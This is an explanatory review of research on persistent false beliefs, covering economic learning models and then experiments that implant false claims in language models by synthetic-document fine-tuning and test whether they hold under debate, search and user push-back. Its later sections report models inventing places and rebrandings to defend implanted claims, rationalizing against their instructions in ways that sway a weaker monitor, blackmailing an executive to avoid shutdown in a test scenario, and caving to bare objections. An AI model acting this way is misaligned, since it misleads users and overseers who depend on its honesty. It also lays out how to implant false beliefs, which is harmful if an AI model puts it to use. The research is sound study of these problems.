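After each test, participants bid for the chance to take another one where every correct answer would count. The bid showed how many questions they thought they could get right, and dividing their mark by that number gave an estimate of how much credit they thought the marker gave. In the first round, they also guessed their score before seeing the mark. The 149 who guessed too high counted as overconfident and the other 40 as underconfident, although some of the 40 had guessed correctly.

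The theory predicts that overconfident people will think worse and worse of the marker and put in less and less effort. Everyone got faster from round to round with practice. The overconfident cut their time by 14 seconds more per round than the rest, but with a standard error of 9 seconds, this could easily be chance. The overconfident group's estimate of the share of correct answers that earned credit was about 0.04 lower in rounds two to four than in round one, but the difference had disappeared by round five. After adjusting for each person's previous estimate, Marray and colleagues found a fall of about 0.01 per round, or 0.05 over the experiment. They found no clear effect among the underconfident.

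The gap between the groups was much larger than any change within them. After the first test, the overconfident already thought that the marker credited about 31% of correct answers, while the others thought 76%. Part of this gap may come from the method, because someone who did badly on the first test was more likely to have guessed too high, and their low mark also made their estimate of the marker look low.

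Marray and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because people partly revised their opinion of their own ability, which the theory rules out. They asked about that opinion only once, so they couldn't check. They also report that Goette and Kozakiewicz, in a similar laboratory study of students, found a small effect in both overconfident and underconfident people, and a larger one when the ability mattered more to people's self-image. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that people blame the world first, but much less to the idea that they treat their own ability as certain.

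### What if the agent can change its mind?

An agent that never reconsiders its ability may be unrealistic. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) lets the agent compare its current model with a rival. The agent switches if the rival made the results so far more than, say, 20 times as probable as the current model did, and it can switch back under the same rule. The agent doesn't do Bayesian updating over the two models. Ba argues that people can't realistically assign probabilities to every possible view of the world, so they work within one until another does clearly better.

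In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. His sales are the sum of his effort and talent, multiplied by the demand for art, plus luck. His true talent is 1, true demand is 2, and the best effort is 1. He is sure of a wrong figure for his talent, but he also considers a rival model that includes the right figure.

Suppose he thinks his talent is 2. His sales are lower than he expected, so he concludes that demand is weak and eventually stops making any effort. His sales are then (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. He expects the same number if demand is 1, since (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, and making no effort would be best if demand really were 1. The rival model can't predict his sales any better, so he then has no reason to switch to it.

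Now suppose he thinks his talent is 0. With an effort of 1 he sells 4, which he can explain only if demand is 4. At that demand he should raise his effort to 2. He then sells 6, which implies a demand of 3, so he should go back to an effort of 1. He keeps alternating while he believes this, and no single figure for demand explains both results. The rival model explains both, so its advantage keeps growing. However stubborn he is, he will eventually give up his low opinion of himself.

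The overconfident artist might still switch before he reaches his resting point. Ba proves that a wrong model with a stable, perfectly fitting resting point has a positive chance of surviving against any rival, including the truth, if the agent's prior gives enough weight to the beliefs that hold there. With a threshold of 20, the artist's prior must give a demand of 1 more than a 1/20 chance. Once he makes no effort, that hypothesis predicts as well as the truth does, so the truth can't get more than 20 times ahead. But the chance of survival may be small, and an overconfident artist can be lucky enough to discover his mistake.

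Underconfidence doesn't always correct itself either. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, shows that slight underconfidence can survive because it doesn't change the agent's choice of effort. As underconfidence grows, it alternates between ranges where it can survive and ranges where it can't, depending on whether the agent can settle on one level of effort. This result requires effort to come in steps. The underconfident forecaster could choose any effort, so she settled at 2.32, where her belief fitted perfectly. Making the steps smaller doesn't eliminate the ranges where underconfidence can't survive. According to the online appendix to *Robust Misspecified Models* (Ba, 2025), their total length stays above some positive minimum, however many levels of effort there are.

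Ba's result could explain why overconfidence is common, because underconfident agents are more likely than overconfident ones to discover their error. This explanation doesn't depend on feelings, unlike the popular one that overconfidence feels good.

Considering more rivals can lead an agent to abandon a correct model. In another of Ba's examples, an agent starts with the correct model, under which several outcomes are equally likely. For each outcome, it also considers a rival that makes that outcome nearly certain. Whatever happens first, one rival will have given it a much higher probability than the correct model did. The agent switches to that rival and then chooses an action for which all the models make the same predictions, so it never gets evidence for switching back. A higher threshold for switching prevents this.

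### Failing to learn without being certain of anything

So far the agent's trouble has come from starting with a false certainty. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, remove it. Their agent faces the same kind of problem as the forecaster:

y = α + βx + luck

Here y is the result, x is the action, α is what the agent achieves without acting, and β is the return to the action. The agent knows that the relationship has this form and how luck is distributed. It has a bell-shaped prior over α and β that rules out no values, and it updates by Bayes' rule. Still, under fairly mild conditions, its estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability 1 for almost every true α and β.

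The difficulty is that the agent can't separate α from β unless x varies. If the forecaster always chooses an effort of 1.5, her average income is 5. This fits the truth, which is 2 + 2 × 1.5, and it fits 2.75 + 1.5 × 1.5 equally well. What she learns about the return in any week depends on how far her effort is from its past average. Call this difference the gap, and let V be the precision of her belief about β, meaning 1 divided by its variance. After many weeks, each new week changes V by roughly:

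V(new) = V(old) + gap²

She will learn the true return only if V grows without limit, so the squared gaps must have an infinite sum.

An agent who keeps adjusting her effort can still produce less and less variation, because when the gap is small she learns little about the return, so her estimate and effort hardly change. Near the end of learning, each week's luck multiplies the gap by a random factor that is 1 on average. A quantity repeatedly multiplied by such factors tends to shrink. For example, raising it by 10% and then lowering it by 10% leaves 99% of it. As V grows, the factors get closer to 1 and the shrinking slows down, so it isn't obvious that the gaps have a finite sum of squares. Most of the proof goes into showing that they do.

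The theorem has two main conditions. The agent's decision rule must be smooth once the agent is nearly certain of α and β, so that a small change in belief leads to a small change in action. The rule must also satisfy what Kaji and colleagues call transversality, which means that the action responds to changes in belief that the current data can't confirm or refute. If the forecaster changes her mind from "2.75 and 1.5" to "2 and 2", her prediction for an effort of 1.5 stays the same, but the effort she considers best rises from 1.5 to 2. Her rule therefore meets the condition. In symbols, if h(a, b) is the action the agent would take if it were sure that α = a and β = b, the condition is:

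h_b ≠ h × h_a

The subscripts stand for the rate at which h changes with each belief. For the forecaster, h equals b, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

If she follows this rule, the beliefs she can settle on lie along the curve a = 2 + 2b − b². Both the overconfident belief (a = 2.75, b = 1.5) and the underconfident one (a = 1.25, b ≈ 2.32) are on it. Heidhues and colleagues had to assume that their agent was certain of its ability. Kaji and colleagues show that a belief like the forecaster's can last without that assumption. If her prior is concentrated closely enough around a suitable point near the overconfident belief, she will stay nearby with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even though she would accept evidence against that belief.

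Luck can also lead an agent that starts without bias to misjudge its own ability. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers over 5,000 periods. The true α and β were both 10, and every advertiser started with the same prior and a correct best guess. By the end, 56% were overconfident, crediting too much of their sales to their own baseline and too little to advertising, and 44% were underconfident. The advertisers differed only in their luck. These percentages come from one choice of true values and prior, so they don't show that learning generally favors overconfidence.

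These agents make a milder error than the one that is certain of its ability. V stops at a finite value, so they never become certain of their wrong estimate of β. An agent that knows its own decision rule, and whose prior gives probability 1 to cases that the theorem covers, is even certain from the start that its estimate will end up wrong. Doob's theorem, which makes Bayesians certain that they will reach the truth, doesn't rule this out, because it requires data that could eventually tell the possibilities apart.

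### Which decision rules escape?

An agent that aims for a fixed result can escape a false belief. Suppose the forecaster wants an income of exactly 5 and chooses the effort she believes will produce it. She chooses 1.5 whether she believes "2.75 and 1.5" or "2 and 2", so her rule violates transversality. Kaji and colleagues analyze a rule that approaches this one as the agent grows certain. If the prior is concentrated around a particular true value, the agent learns both numbers with probability close to 1. Its corrections to stay on target get smaller and smaller, but they shrink slowly enough that it keeps learning about β.

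Ignoring one's beliefs altogether doesn't help. If the forecaster always made the same effort, she would get no variation. The same problem affects an advertiser who thinks so highly of advertising that it always spends its full budget.

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that jump instead of changing smoothly, and some of these keep producing information. For example, an agent could deliberately alternate between slightly more and slightly less than its average effort. Thompson sampling should work too, since it would keep the forecaster's effort varying for as long as she was unsure of the return. But Kaji and colleagues report in a companion paper that agents that plan ahead and see the value of information still fail to learn, much like agents that stop exploring once things seem good enough.

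This assumes that the agent learns only from its own results, in a stable world where the relationship is linear. Outside data or compulsory experiments could change the outcome. If the open-minded forecaster had to work at a different level of effort for one week every year, she would eventually learn both how much her skill brings in and how much her effort adds. A forecaster who was certain of her skill would revise only her opinion of the market after the same weeks.

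## Do language models defend what training put into them?

The overconfident agents in economic models are certain of their ability because an economist made them that way. Similarly, researchers can train a language model to treat a false claim as true, then argue against the claim to see whether the model gives it up. Nearly all the claims in these experiments are about the world, such as the result of a vote or the right temperature for baking a cake. Because these are not self-hypotheses, the results bear on how models protect beliefs in general.

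### How to implant a false belief

The main method is synthetic document fine-tuning. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises thousands of these documents. Researchers fine-tune the target model to predict this text, much as it learned to predict real text in pretraining.

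Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims this way, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each claim took 40,000 documents of roughly a page, which cost about $80 to generate. They mixed in as many ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. They sorted the claims into four classes by how hard each should be for the model to accept.

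| Class | Number | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

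They compared the method with a system prompt that asserted the claim and with an editing technique that changes the weights where a fact seems to be stored. The prompt was the most convincing of 20 that another model had written.

A model could learn to repeat "cakes bake at 450°F" (the usual figure is 350°F) without connecting it to anything else. So Slocum and colleagues gave models tasks that depend on the claim indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Models trained on the documents usually relied on the false claim here too, as did models that had only the system prompt, but the edited models mostly didn't. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones.

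### Arguing with the model

Models given a false claim in a system prompt behaved much like models trained on documents asserting it, until someone challenged the claim. In the self-scrutiny test, researchers told the models they had just been trained on something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly in the trained models but substantially in the prompted ones. One of the false claims was that Kansas voters had passed an abortion amendment, which 59% of them actually rejected. The trained model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information", while the prompted model gave the true result.

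In the debate test, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to talk the first model out of its claim. Except for claims in the egregious class, the trained models kept most of their claims, while the prompted models often abandoned theirs. Trained models often argued back with details from the invented world. When the opponent objected that 52–48 was too narrow a result to change the law so quickly, the Kansas model cited high rural turnout, which it said had offset the opposition in "Camden County", a county that does not exist in Kansas.

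That exchange is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it looks. The opponent complained about the margin and the campaign's messaging but never mentioned the result. A narrow majority is enough to pass an amendment, so someone who remembered the vote passing would have had little reason to give in.

Longer reasoning didn't do much to weaken implanted beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and tried four ways of making it reason longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments). None consistently reduced the model's belief in the claims, and it changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one case it recalled that 350°F was common advice for cakes but settled on the implanted 450°F.

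Belief broke down mainly where a claim contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when Slocum and colleagues gave it a text stating that law and asked what was wrong. Models also did badly on egregious claims when they had to compare full descriptions of the true and the false world.

The best predictor of success was the probability the original model had assigned to the false answer, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. So the model's prior mattered, as it would for a Bayesian.

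In other ways the training was unlike a Bayesian weighing of evidence. Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Even when the notice listed the false parts, models absorbed the more plausible claims almost as well as before. When asked, they could easily tell that the documents were false. Giving the invented documents more credible sources made little difference. Training the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that the claim was true did prevent belief. The strength of an implanted belief is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the evidence for it.

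Models trained to hold a false belief still respond to contrary evidence. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts, their belief in the false claim fell substantially. Slocum and colleagues also ran the reverse test, giving the original model search results that supported the false claim, and its answers moved about as far toward that claim. A trained model seems roughly as ready to give up an implanted belief as an ordinary model is to give up a real one.

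The search results changed beliefs more often than the debate did, perhaps because pointing out a contradiction doesn't show which assumption to drop. A full account of what really happened also gives a good rival explanation, which mattered in Dorling's examples too.

### Looking inside

A model might give the false answer while representing it internally as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while processing text. They trained it to separate true statements from false ones on ordinary subjects, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probe generally classified the implanted version as true and the real facts as false.

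But the prompted models also passed this test, even though they gave up their claims under pressure, so passing it is weak evidence that a model holds a belief firmly. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. This time they included implanted claims in the probe's training, so that it could learn any features that distinguished the false ones, and tested it on topics left out of that training. The probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

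Even when the probe flags a claim, the model may not disbelieve it. The invented documents used words such as "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on traces of that wording.

### Beliefs on demand

Implanting each claim separately is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make one model believe any claim they put in a special tag in its system prompt. They trained it on documents about many false claims, each placed after a tag containing its claim. Then they put new claims in the tag.

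A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about new claims, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after 10,000.

The same generator had written the new claims and the training claims, which made the test easier. On false claims from two public collections, the belief rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of new claims, but mostly because it followed the tag as if it were an instruction. It usually cited the prompt, so its belief rate never exceeded 0.2.

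The smaller model behaved much like one trained on a single claim. For example, it invented authorities to support the false claim and dismissed the true version as outdated. But it gave way more often than single-claim models when a user challenged it. In this test, the user first asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite and tells it to correct itself. The trained model still asserted the false claim after both rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

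A further round of reinforcement learning raised the figure to 55%. It rewarded responses that acted on the claim without mentioning the tag, which is almost exactly how Sutradhar and Roger defined belief. They warn that training on their own measure makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may just have learned to stop saying where the claim came from.

They therefore also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model's internal state is pushing it toward. At each layer they examined, they counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. When the original model reached the end of the tag, the average count was 0.534 for a false claim and 0.007 for a true one. After the document training, the counts were 0.013 and 0.010, so the count no longer distinguished false claims from true ones.

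This is better evidence than the belief rate because the training never rewarded a low count, but it isn't conclusive. The training also reduced the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model had become less likely to flag falsehoods there in general. And before the reinforcement learning, a claim's count didn't predict whether the model would stand by the claim under push-back. Afterward it did to some extent, and the model more often gave up claims with higher counts.

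One of their experiments comes closer to testing a self-hypothesis. They gave the model, acting as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown, a tagged claim that the mailbox was a live corporate account. A version of the larger model with both stages of training blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with the claim and 13 of 120 without it, which isn't a clear difference. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that models believe such statements about their own situation, since a model that changed its behavior might only be going along with the prompt. Hu, Wright and colleagues (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*) and Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) found that training on documents about the model itself can change its behavior.

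### Excuses or plain persistence?

Holding on to a belief under challenge counts as protecting it only if the agent blames some other assumption.

In one of Sutradhar and Roger's push-back conversations, the false claim was that Netflix began in Los Gatos in 1998. After each rebuttal, the model replied that the claim was accurate, and it finally denied that authoritative references contradicted the claim. It never suggested why the user might have found otherwise. The model only persisted, as did the Kansas model in the self-scrutiny test. Both studies' rates of holding firm combine such cases with any in which the model made a real excuse.

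Other transcripts contain auxiliary hypotheses. One model had a tagged claim that Microsoft began in Seattle in 1978. When the user mentioned business records of a Microsoft office in Albuquerque in 1975, the model answered that Albuquerque was "an early operational location, not the founding site". The model accepted the records but kept the claim by adding an assumption about them.

Another model defended the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When shown Apple's own account, which says the company started in Cupertino in 1976, it invented a 2006 rebranding of the Cupertino offices that had supposedly confused people. By Gershman's standard this is a poor ad hoc hypothesis, because it is improbable to begin with and doesn't explain why Apple's account gives the date as 1976. The same answer also mentions a 1977 logo "for the original Apple Computer", which contradicts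 a 1995 founding.

However, both users had asked the model to reconcile the two accounts, so the answers show that models can invent auxiliary hypotheses on request, but not how often they do so unasked.

A test by Slocum and colleagues comes closer to Duhem's problem. They showed the Kansas model its own account of the vote, told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written the text, and asked what was false. The model picked on a side issue, whether courts were still blocking the six-week abortion ban, and repeated that the amendment had passed. Knowing that something in the account was wrong, it looked for the error at the edge and left the center alone. (Its complaint about the ban was so muddled that it partly confirmed what it was criticizing.)

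Slocum and colleagues also confronted models with outside facts that conflicted with the implanted claims. The models' replies often kept both, with phrases like "this requires a nuanced understanding of". Such a reply leaves room for an auxiliary hypothesis without stating one, so nobody can check that hypothesis the way a technician could check the forecaster's feed.

Neither study counted how often a model blamed a specific assumption, or measured how probable the model had considered that assumption beforehand. The evidence that the beliefs persist is therefore much stronger than the evidence that models protect them with auxiliary hypotheses, which comes mainly from a few transcripts.

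### When training settles the choice first

Training can also instill a tendency to make certain choices. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what a model writes when later instructions oppose such a tendency. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, which reasoned in writing before each answer. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, they rewarded it for a single preference, either for safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs.

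Researchers gave a model a "constitution", a list of principles in its system prompt that called for the opposite of what it had been trained to do. After more rounds of training, the model followed the constitution less often, and its written reasoning contained more rationalization. For example, one model that was told to choose the greatest long-term benefit took the immediate payoff and wrote of the later one, "I may not even need it in a year". Another decided that writing a racist essay would help society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

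Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated from 1 to 5 how much each piece of reasoning worked toward a fixed conclusion. Its ratings were within a point of a human's on 46 of 50 examples from one setting. Rationalization increased with training in either direction. A model trained to play safe argued for safety when its instructions called for risk, and a model trained to take risks argued for risk when its instructions called for safety. This would be expected if the training had settled the choice and the reasons came afterward.

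Part of the effect may come from the main prompt, in which Howe and Carroll asked the model to state the answer it thought was right before it worked through the principles. The model therefore already had an answer to defend. When they simply told it to follow the constitution, it complied more often, though in most settings compliance still fell as training went on. They ran each experiment only once, with about 60 test questions per setting, so the size of the increase is uncertain. They also found that a weaker model checking for violations can approve answers it would otherwise have rejected when it reads such reasoning.

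The excuses in these answers resemble auxiliary hypotheses. "I may not even need it in a year" is an added assumption that makes the immediate payoff look consistent with a rule about long-term benefit. But the model is using it to protect a trained preference against an instruction. A constitution isn't evidence that the preference is mistaken, and the experiment didn't require the model to hold a false belief about the world or itself.

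## Do language models favor what they have already said?

The beliefs and preferences in the last section came from training. A model can also commit to an answer during a conversation, and that answer then stays in its context. If the model later has to decide whether the answer was right, it is judging its own past action, so its belief about the answer is a self-hypothesis in a modest sense. The experiments seem to contradict each other. In some, models stick to their earlier answers, and in others they drop correct answers as soon as a user objects.

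### With and without the earlier answer in view

Researchers can delete a model's earlier answer from the conversation and ask again, whereas they can't make a human forecaster forget an earlier forecast. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked it which of two latitudes was right for a given city and recorded the probability it gave to each. In a second turn, they told it that another model had answered the same question and gave that model's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. This fictional adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer blanked out. In half of the conditions the conversation showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

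Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39% of the time with that answer visible and 85% of the time with it hidden. Gemma never changed its answer when that answer was visible and the adviser's was blank.

Seeing its own earlier answer should have made little difference to Gemma's confidence. Gemma had computed the answer from a question that was still in its context, so the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal Bayesian that starts from Gemma's first probabilities. When the adviser gave no advice, Gemma's final confidence matched the ideal almost exactly if its earlier answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible.

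To test whether Gemma was just copying the earlier letter without rereading the question, the researchers gave it a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it wasn't copying blindly, though it may still lean on the earlier letter when a question is hard. In another control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model. The bias disappeared, with changes in 33% of cases when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden.

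So Gemma favored an answer only when the conversation presented it as Gemma's own. A larger Gemma model and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. But the models had to reply with a single option, so they couldn't explain why the adviser might be wrong. The experiment therefore measures persistence and can't show whether a model would blame an auxiliary hypothesis.

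### Too much weight on disagreement

The same experiment also found the opposite error. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule gives:

posterior odds = (0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) = 1.71

That is a confidence of 63%, so the model should keep its answer. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement an average of 2.58 times as strongly as an ideal Bayesian would. In this example, a reaction of that size would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch.

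On a question with two options, a Bayesian should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than her own confidence. With an adviser who was right 50% of the time, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77%, even though it had been told that 50% accuracy was no better than chance. With advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

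Gemma gave agreement only about 10% too much weight, so a general eagerness to go along with the adviser doesn't explain its overreaction to disagreement. Confirmation bias doesn't explain it either, because that would favor agreement over disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential to criticism.

The two errors can mask each other. When Gemma saw its own answer and the adviser disagreed, its final confidence was only about 9 points too high on average, because its bias toward that answer offset most of the overreaction. Someone who tested only that condition might conclude that the model was close to rational.

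### Does reasoning drift toward its starting point?

A model that reasons in writing also commits itself step by step. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues tests whether its later steps move predictably toward its opening view. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, gives a probability for the answer "yes" near the start of the reasoning and again later. He and colleagues then fit a straight line across many questions:

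change in belief = M × first belief + constant + error

The slope M is the score. If first beliefs don't predict the change, M should be near zero. A positive M means a model leaning toward "yes" tends to move further toward "yes" than one leaning toward "no". With an M of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 is expected to rise 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.2.

The study covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models received either no special instructions, instructions to be critical of their own views, or instructions to argue only for what they already believed. When a single model reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. It averaged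 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. These figures are for each step, so the effect can build up. Asking for self-criticism barely helped. When two copies of a model debated each other about forecasts, no score was clearly different from zero.

But a score can differ from zero for reasons unrelated to defending a belief. Suppose a model's belief never changes, but the judge reads it with some random error each time. When the first reading is too high, the second will usually be lower, which makes the slope negative. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the slope is:

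−(variance of the error) / (variance of the beliefs + variance of the error)

If the standard deviation is 0.3 for beliefs across questions and 0.1 for the errors, this comes to −0.1. Noise of that size could completely hide a real drift of 0.1.

Hedging has the opposite effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure throughout, but opens cautiously and sounds 77% sure. If it understates all its beliefs in proportion, the score is about +0.1, even though it hasn't defended any belief. Real underconfidence can also produce a positive score. If things that a model rates 70% likely happen 80% of the time, good evidence will tend to raise its confidence.

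Hedging is a serious worry because the judge is told to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after reading each step. The opening lines of an argument are often unpersuasive, so the judge could grow more confident as it reads on even if the model's confidence stayed the same.

The best evidence that the score measures something harmful is that, in forecasting, the combinations with scores further from zero also made worse predictions. Those with a score near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with a score around 0.04 did worse. If cautious openings fully explained the scores, the final forecasts shouldn't get worse. But this check isn't possible for disputed opinions, where the scores were highest, and He and colleagues report that they couldn't demonstrate the link for papers. Oddly, the instruction to argue only for an existing belief gave three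 of the six models a negative score there. These models may have started so close to 0 or 1 that they had little room to move further out.

*From Drift to Coherence* measures the model's probabilities directly instead of using a judge. It has Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. On average, the probabilities drift over the first five or so answers and then settle. Starting the list with five answers the model gave independently removes most of the drift. So this model's own answers did move its beliefs at first, but an average over many runs doesn't show whether each run moved toward its own first answer.

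### Whose claim is it?

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the bias depended on whose answer the model saw. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the apparent source of a mistake in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the part of the conversation that holds a model's own reasoning, and asked the model to name and correct any errors. In other runs, they also repeated the wrong step, character for character, as a user message, a tool's output, or an entry in the system's memory.

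Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the arithmetic mistakes in its own reasoning, but it pointed out 87% of them when they also appeared as memory entries. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out 53% and 93%, respectively. Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one outside label clearly helped the model point out mistakes, and the most effective label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

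Much of this effect seems to come from the format of the conversation rather than from a model protecting its own work. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step, which means they had not kept believing it. Relabeling the step made no clear difference to how many final answers were right. Setting the claim apart in a pair of tags, with no source named, raised the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 17% to 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result.

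Chen and colleagues think this happens because training rewards models for responding to messages from others, but rarely for rejecting a specific sentence in their own reasoning. General warnings didn't help. When the researchers told Qwen its previous thoughts might contain errors, it named the mistake in only 3% of cases.

Another of their tests is harder to explain by what a model happens to mention. On arithmetic problems that Qwen had solved correctly, a wrong claim placed in its own reasoning became its final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3% when the same claim came from an outside source. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat its memory as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%, so the resistance to them was easy to overcome.

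The researchers wrote all these mistakes themselves, so "the model's own claim" means only text in a certain place. A single word can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave models moral dilemmas, each with a position the model hadn't favored on a seven-point scale. When they described this position as "your previous answer", GPT-4o came to prefer it to its real first choice 91% of the time. It did so 44% of the time when they attributed the position to the user, and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. In a smaller follow-up, the word "your" accounted for most of the effect. The newer GPT-5.4 adopted the answer falsely attributed to it only 12% of the time.

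Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it more likely to abandon its current answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed a model an argument for a wrong option after it had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Seven models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average.

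Both results make more sense if models give extra weight to anything presented as their own. If they were defending the particular answer they had just given, presenting the counterargument as theirs shouldn't make it more persuasive. The extra weight could come from a self-hypothesis like "my reasoning is reliable" or from a habit of continuing whatever the transcript attributes to them, and these experiments can't tell us which.

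### Giving in to a bare objection

Users often object without offering an argument. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning, then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was right. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
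|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Claude's performance held steady when it was asked whether it was sure but fell sharply when it was told it was wrong. GPT-5.2 did worse after the question, which contains no claim, than after the contradiction. A model that weighed objections as evidence would do worse after the contradiction, so the different wordings seem to have triggered different learned responses.

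Some doubt after "You are wrong!" is reasonable, since users presumably say this more often about wrong answers. If they say it twice as often about wrong answers as about right ones, Claude's confidence in a typical answer should fall from about 66%, its initial accuracy, to about 49%. But when a question has many possible answers, the original can still be the best guess at 49%.

When told "You are wrong!", Claude gave up 93 of its 131 correct first answers (71%) and corrected 11 of its 69 wrong ones (16%). Gemini gave up 14 of 169 (8%) and corrected 11 of 31 (35%). Gemini was therefore more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. A model that was merely stubborn or merely compliant would not show this difference. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports results closer to Claude's for two smaller models, which abandoned 42% and 43% of their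 right answers under pushback but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

### What decides whether a model holds or caves?

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Most questions were about whether someone's conduct in a short story was morally wrong.

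A model's response to one kind of objection barely predicted its response to another. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the objection. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without giving another, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 percentage points. Across ten of the models, the rankings for the two kinds of objection were essentially uncorrelated, so calling a model stubborn or compliant makes little sense without specifying the kind of objection.

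Objections also had more effect when a model was less certain of its answer. Huang and Zhang first asked each model the same question 21 times. Objections moved verdicts by nearly 40 points more on questions where at least four of the 21 answers disagreed with the rest than on questions where all the answers agreed. Kumaran and colleagues' confidence thresholds fit this pattern. The pattern isn't in itself a sign of bias, because a Bayesian would also change her mind more easily when unsure. But Claude Sonnet 5 gave way 17.5 points more often even on questions where its 21 answers had all agreed, whereas Claude Opus 5 didn't move at any level of certainty.

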